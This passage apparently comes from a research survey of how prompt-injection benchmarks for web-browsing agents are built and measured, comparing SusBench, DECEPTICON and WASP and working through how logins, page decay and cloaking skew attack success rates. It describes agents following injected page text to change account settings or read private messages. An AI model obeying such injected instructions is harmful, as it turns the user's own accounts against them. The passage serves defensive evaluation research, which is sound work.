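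*SusBench*, which alters live pages, and *DECEPTICON*, which includes saved copies of real sites, compromise between realism and control. Agents in *DECEPTICON* were slightly less susceptible on the saved copies than on artificial pages, but the tasks also differed, so the environment may not explain the difference. Saved copies also do not change or refuse visitors as live sites can. Researchers could measure the effect of using a copy directly by running the same agent on the same tasks on a live site and a fresh copy of it, and counting separately the visits that the live site refuses.

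Results also depend on whether the agent is logged in to the user's accounts. In WASP, the harness had already logged in. Without a login, the same agent could not have changed the user's account settings or read private messages, even if it followed the injection. Tests with logged-in accounts therefore overstate the danger to an agent that browses without them, and crawls without accounts understate the exposure of an agent that has them.

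Timing affects any test that uses real pages. About a third of the injections in page elements were gone when Khodayari and colleagues returned to the pages in January 2026. They also reloaded pages in an ordinary browser and checked by hand, which makes it less likely that the text was missing because of cloaking, where a site shows an automated browser a different page from the one a person would see.

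Suppose a researcher sends an agent to 100 pages from a three-month-old list of pages with injections. The injection has disappeared from 34 of them, and the agent follows the injection on 6 of the other 66. The attack success rate is 9% on pages that still have an injection, but a researcher who didn't check for missing injections would report 6%. Loading each page in an ordinary browser just before the agent's visit would catch most of the missing injections, although it could not confirm that the site serves the agent the same page.
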